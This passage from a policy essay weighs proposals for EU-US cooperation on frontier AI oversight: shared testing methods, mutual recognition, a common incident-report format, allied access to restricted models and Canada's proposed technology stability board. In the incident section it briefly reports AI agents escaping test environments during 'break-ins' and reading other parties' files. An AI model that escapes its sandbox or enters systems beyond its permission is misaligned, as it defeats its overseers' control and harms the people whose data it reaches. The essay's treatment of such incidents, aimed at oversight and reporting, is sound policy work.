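Most of this trouble comes from having to arrange an exemption after the letter has arrived. BIS could instead write an exemption for named allied regulators into any future control before there is a dispute. Such an exemption would fit well in the published control that Mayer Brown suggests, which would use a holding category of the export rules called 0Y521.

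### Shared tests and mutual recognition

The least ambitious proposal, recommended by Marzia Giambertoni of RAND, is to make the two sides' tests compatible. The Atlantic Council adds regular policy talks, to avoid surprises, and joint exercises in which officials work through possible AI threats and each other's likely responses. It published these ideas in April, before the executive order and the export controls. The licence case above would be a good subject for a joint exercise.

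EU and US testers can share a method without sharing the questions, which addresses the usual objection that shared tests could leak to developers or attackers. They could agree on the size of the practice network, the number of attempts a model gets, and what counts as a successful break-in. Each side could then build its own network in secret. The international network of AI institutes has already compared methods in this way on an open model.

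Mutual recognition would go further, with each side accepting the other's evaluations. The EU and the United States already accept many of each other's inspections of medicine factories. Developers would save time, and the AI Office would need fewer testers.

The objection is that American and European drug inspectors look for the same faults, while CAISI tests for threats to American security and the AI Office tests for compliance with EU law. The AI Office would also be relying on a body that cannot compel developers to cooperate. It therefore seems sensible to recognise measurements but not judgments. For example, the AI Office could accept CAISI's finding that a safeguard stopped 97 out of 100 attacks and decide for itself whether three failures were too many. Even this would require the confidentiality arrangement that Article 78 calls for and some way for European experts to check CAISI's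 work.

### A common incident format

After the summer's break-ins, OpenAI had to describe the same escape to several authorities. In February 2025, the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, had published a common framework for reporting AI incidents, but it is voluntary and covers all kinds of AI.

The rules differ in which incidents developers must report and how quickly. New York requires a report within 72 hours and California normally within 15 days, while the EU's Code of Practice sets deadlines of two to 15 days depending on the harm. If an agent escaped a test and read a stranger's files without doing any damage, the Code would set no obvious deadline for reporting it. California counts a loss of control only if it kills or injures someone. The FRONTIER Act would probably cover the case, since the bill's summary lists loss of control without mentioning harm. The bill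 also covers models that a company uses only internally.

A common form could cover the facts that are the same whatever the deadline: which model was involved, what it did, whose systems it entered and when the company noticed. A company could send that part to every authority and add what each law requires. Regulators who shared these reports could then spot contradictions between them. The form would not remove the differences between the laws, and critics could say that it is pointless until the definitions match. California's law already allows the state to accept reports made under an equivalent federal standard. Applying the same principle between the EU and the US would require new law.

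A shared incident file would also attract thieves, since it could describe unrepaired flaws. Technical details should therefore be shared separately and later. The June executive order created a Treasury-led clearinghouse that checks software flaws and coordinates repairs with AI companies and infrastructure operators. The order doesn't mention foreign agencies, but ENISA would be an obvious partner because Europe and the United States use much of the same software.

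### Agreed access for allies

The trusted-partner idea that diplomats discussed at the G7 summit in June and the access blueprint that the Commission promised in July are both meant to settle in advance which allies may use restricted models. The United States objects that every extra user adds a risk of theft, and that if all 27 EU countries are promised access, the models will be only as secure as the least careful country keeps them.

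An agreement could address this by granting access to named organisations instead of countries. ENISA, the AI Office's testers and a few dozen banks and grid operators could qualify by meeting a common security standard, and lose access if they broke it. Washington would probably want to keep a right to suspend them in an emergency. Europe could accept that if the agreement required Washington to give reasons and a few days' notice. Nobody received both in June. Regulators ought to be the easiest to admit, because there are few of them and they can work on the developer's own servers.

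### Canada's Technology Stability Board

In mid-September, Canadian prime minister Mark Carney made the most ambitious proposal, calling for an international "technology stability" body (CityNews' *As the debate over AI’s safety rages on around the world* (2026)). He based the idea on the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system and makes recommendations. A week later, Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, said that the new body would evaluate AI models before their release and that he had discussed it with his G7 counterparts (Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*).

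On 22 September, Canada and 19 other countries, including Germany, Finland and Ireland, called on UN members to explore a similar institution. It would set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models crossed certain capability thresholds. The same day, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*).

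His opposition is the main obstacle, since most of the models the board would want to test are American. In 2026 his administration asked developers for a time not to give unreleased models to Britain's AI Security Institute. Canada is also an awkward sponsor because it pulled out of trade talks with the United States in August. Supporters can reply that the board could begin without the United States, by agreeing on tests, examining models already on sale and collecting incident reports, and that a later president might join a board that already worked.

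The comparison with finance also has a weakness, because the Financial Stability Board makes recommendations for national regulators to carry out using their legal powers, and doesn't inspect banks itself. An AI board that tested models would therefore have a different role. If it only made recommendations, it would depend on national regulators, which most countries, including the United States, don't yet have for frontier AI. The EU has one, so it might gain more from the board than most members would.

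In September, Aidan Gomez of Cohere objected to letting a few Silicon Valley companies set the standards and "pull up the ladder behind them". He was criticising Dario Amodei's request for looser antitrust rules so that AI companies could work together on safety. His objection could also apply to a new board, because it would need experts and many of them work for those companies. Giving the votes to governments would help, provided that they hired some experts of their own.

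By 3 December the board was still a proposal. Days after an apparent attack on Canadian government systems, Solomon said the need for it had become "more urgent", but he did not say whether it would definitely be set up (Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026)).

### The dispute over EU technology law

An older dispute could derail all these proposals. Trump accuses the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies. In August 2025 he threatened countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory with tariffs and with restrictions on exports of American technology and chips. That December his trade representative threatened measures against European service companies and named Mistral AI among them.

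The Commission answers that EU laws apply to every company doing business in the EU, wherever it is based, and that the EU has a sovereign right to regulate its own market. The text of the AI Act supports this, since it relies on a count of training operations, which does not depend on where a developer is based. The AI Office also sent its August requests to Chinese companies. The two American companies now facing possible proceedings had disclosed the break-ins themselves.

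The American complaint still has some merit. Most leading developers are American, so a neutral rule falls mainly on them, and the EU calculates its fines on worldwide sales. But an unequal effect is weak evidence of an intention to discriminate, and California, New York and Illinois, which are unlikely to be hostile to American companies as such, have passed laws with similar aims. Washington has a better argument against the size of the EU's fines, which are much larger than the states', than against the duties the EU imposes. The Commission would strengthen its case if it pursued a Chinese or European developer just as hard for a comparable failure.

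In June the Commission complained of discrimination when Washington cut off its allies along with everyone else. Trump had already threatened in 2025 to restrict access to American technology over the EU's digital rules. If he extended that threat to models, BIS could delay the AI Office's licence for reasons unrelated to security, and the Commission would find that hard to prove.
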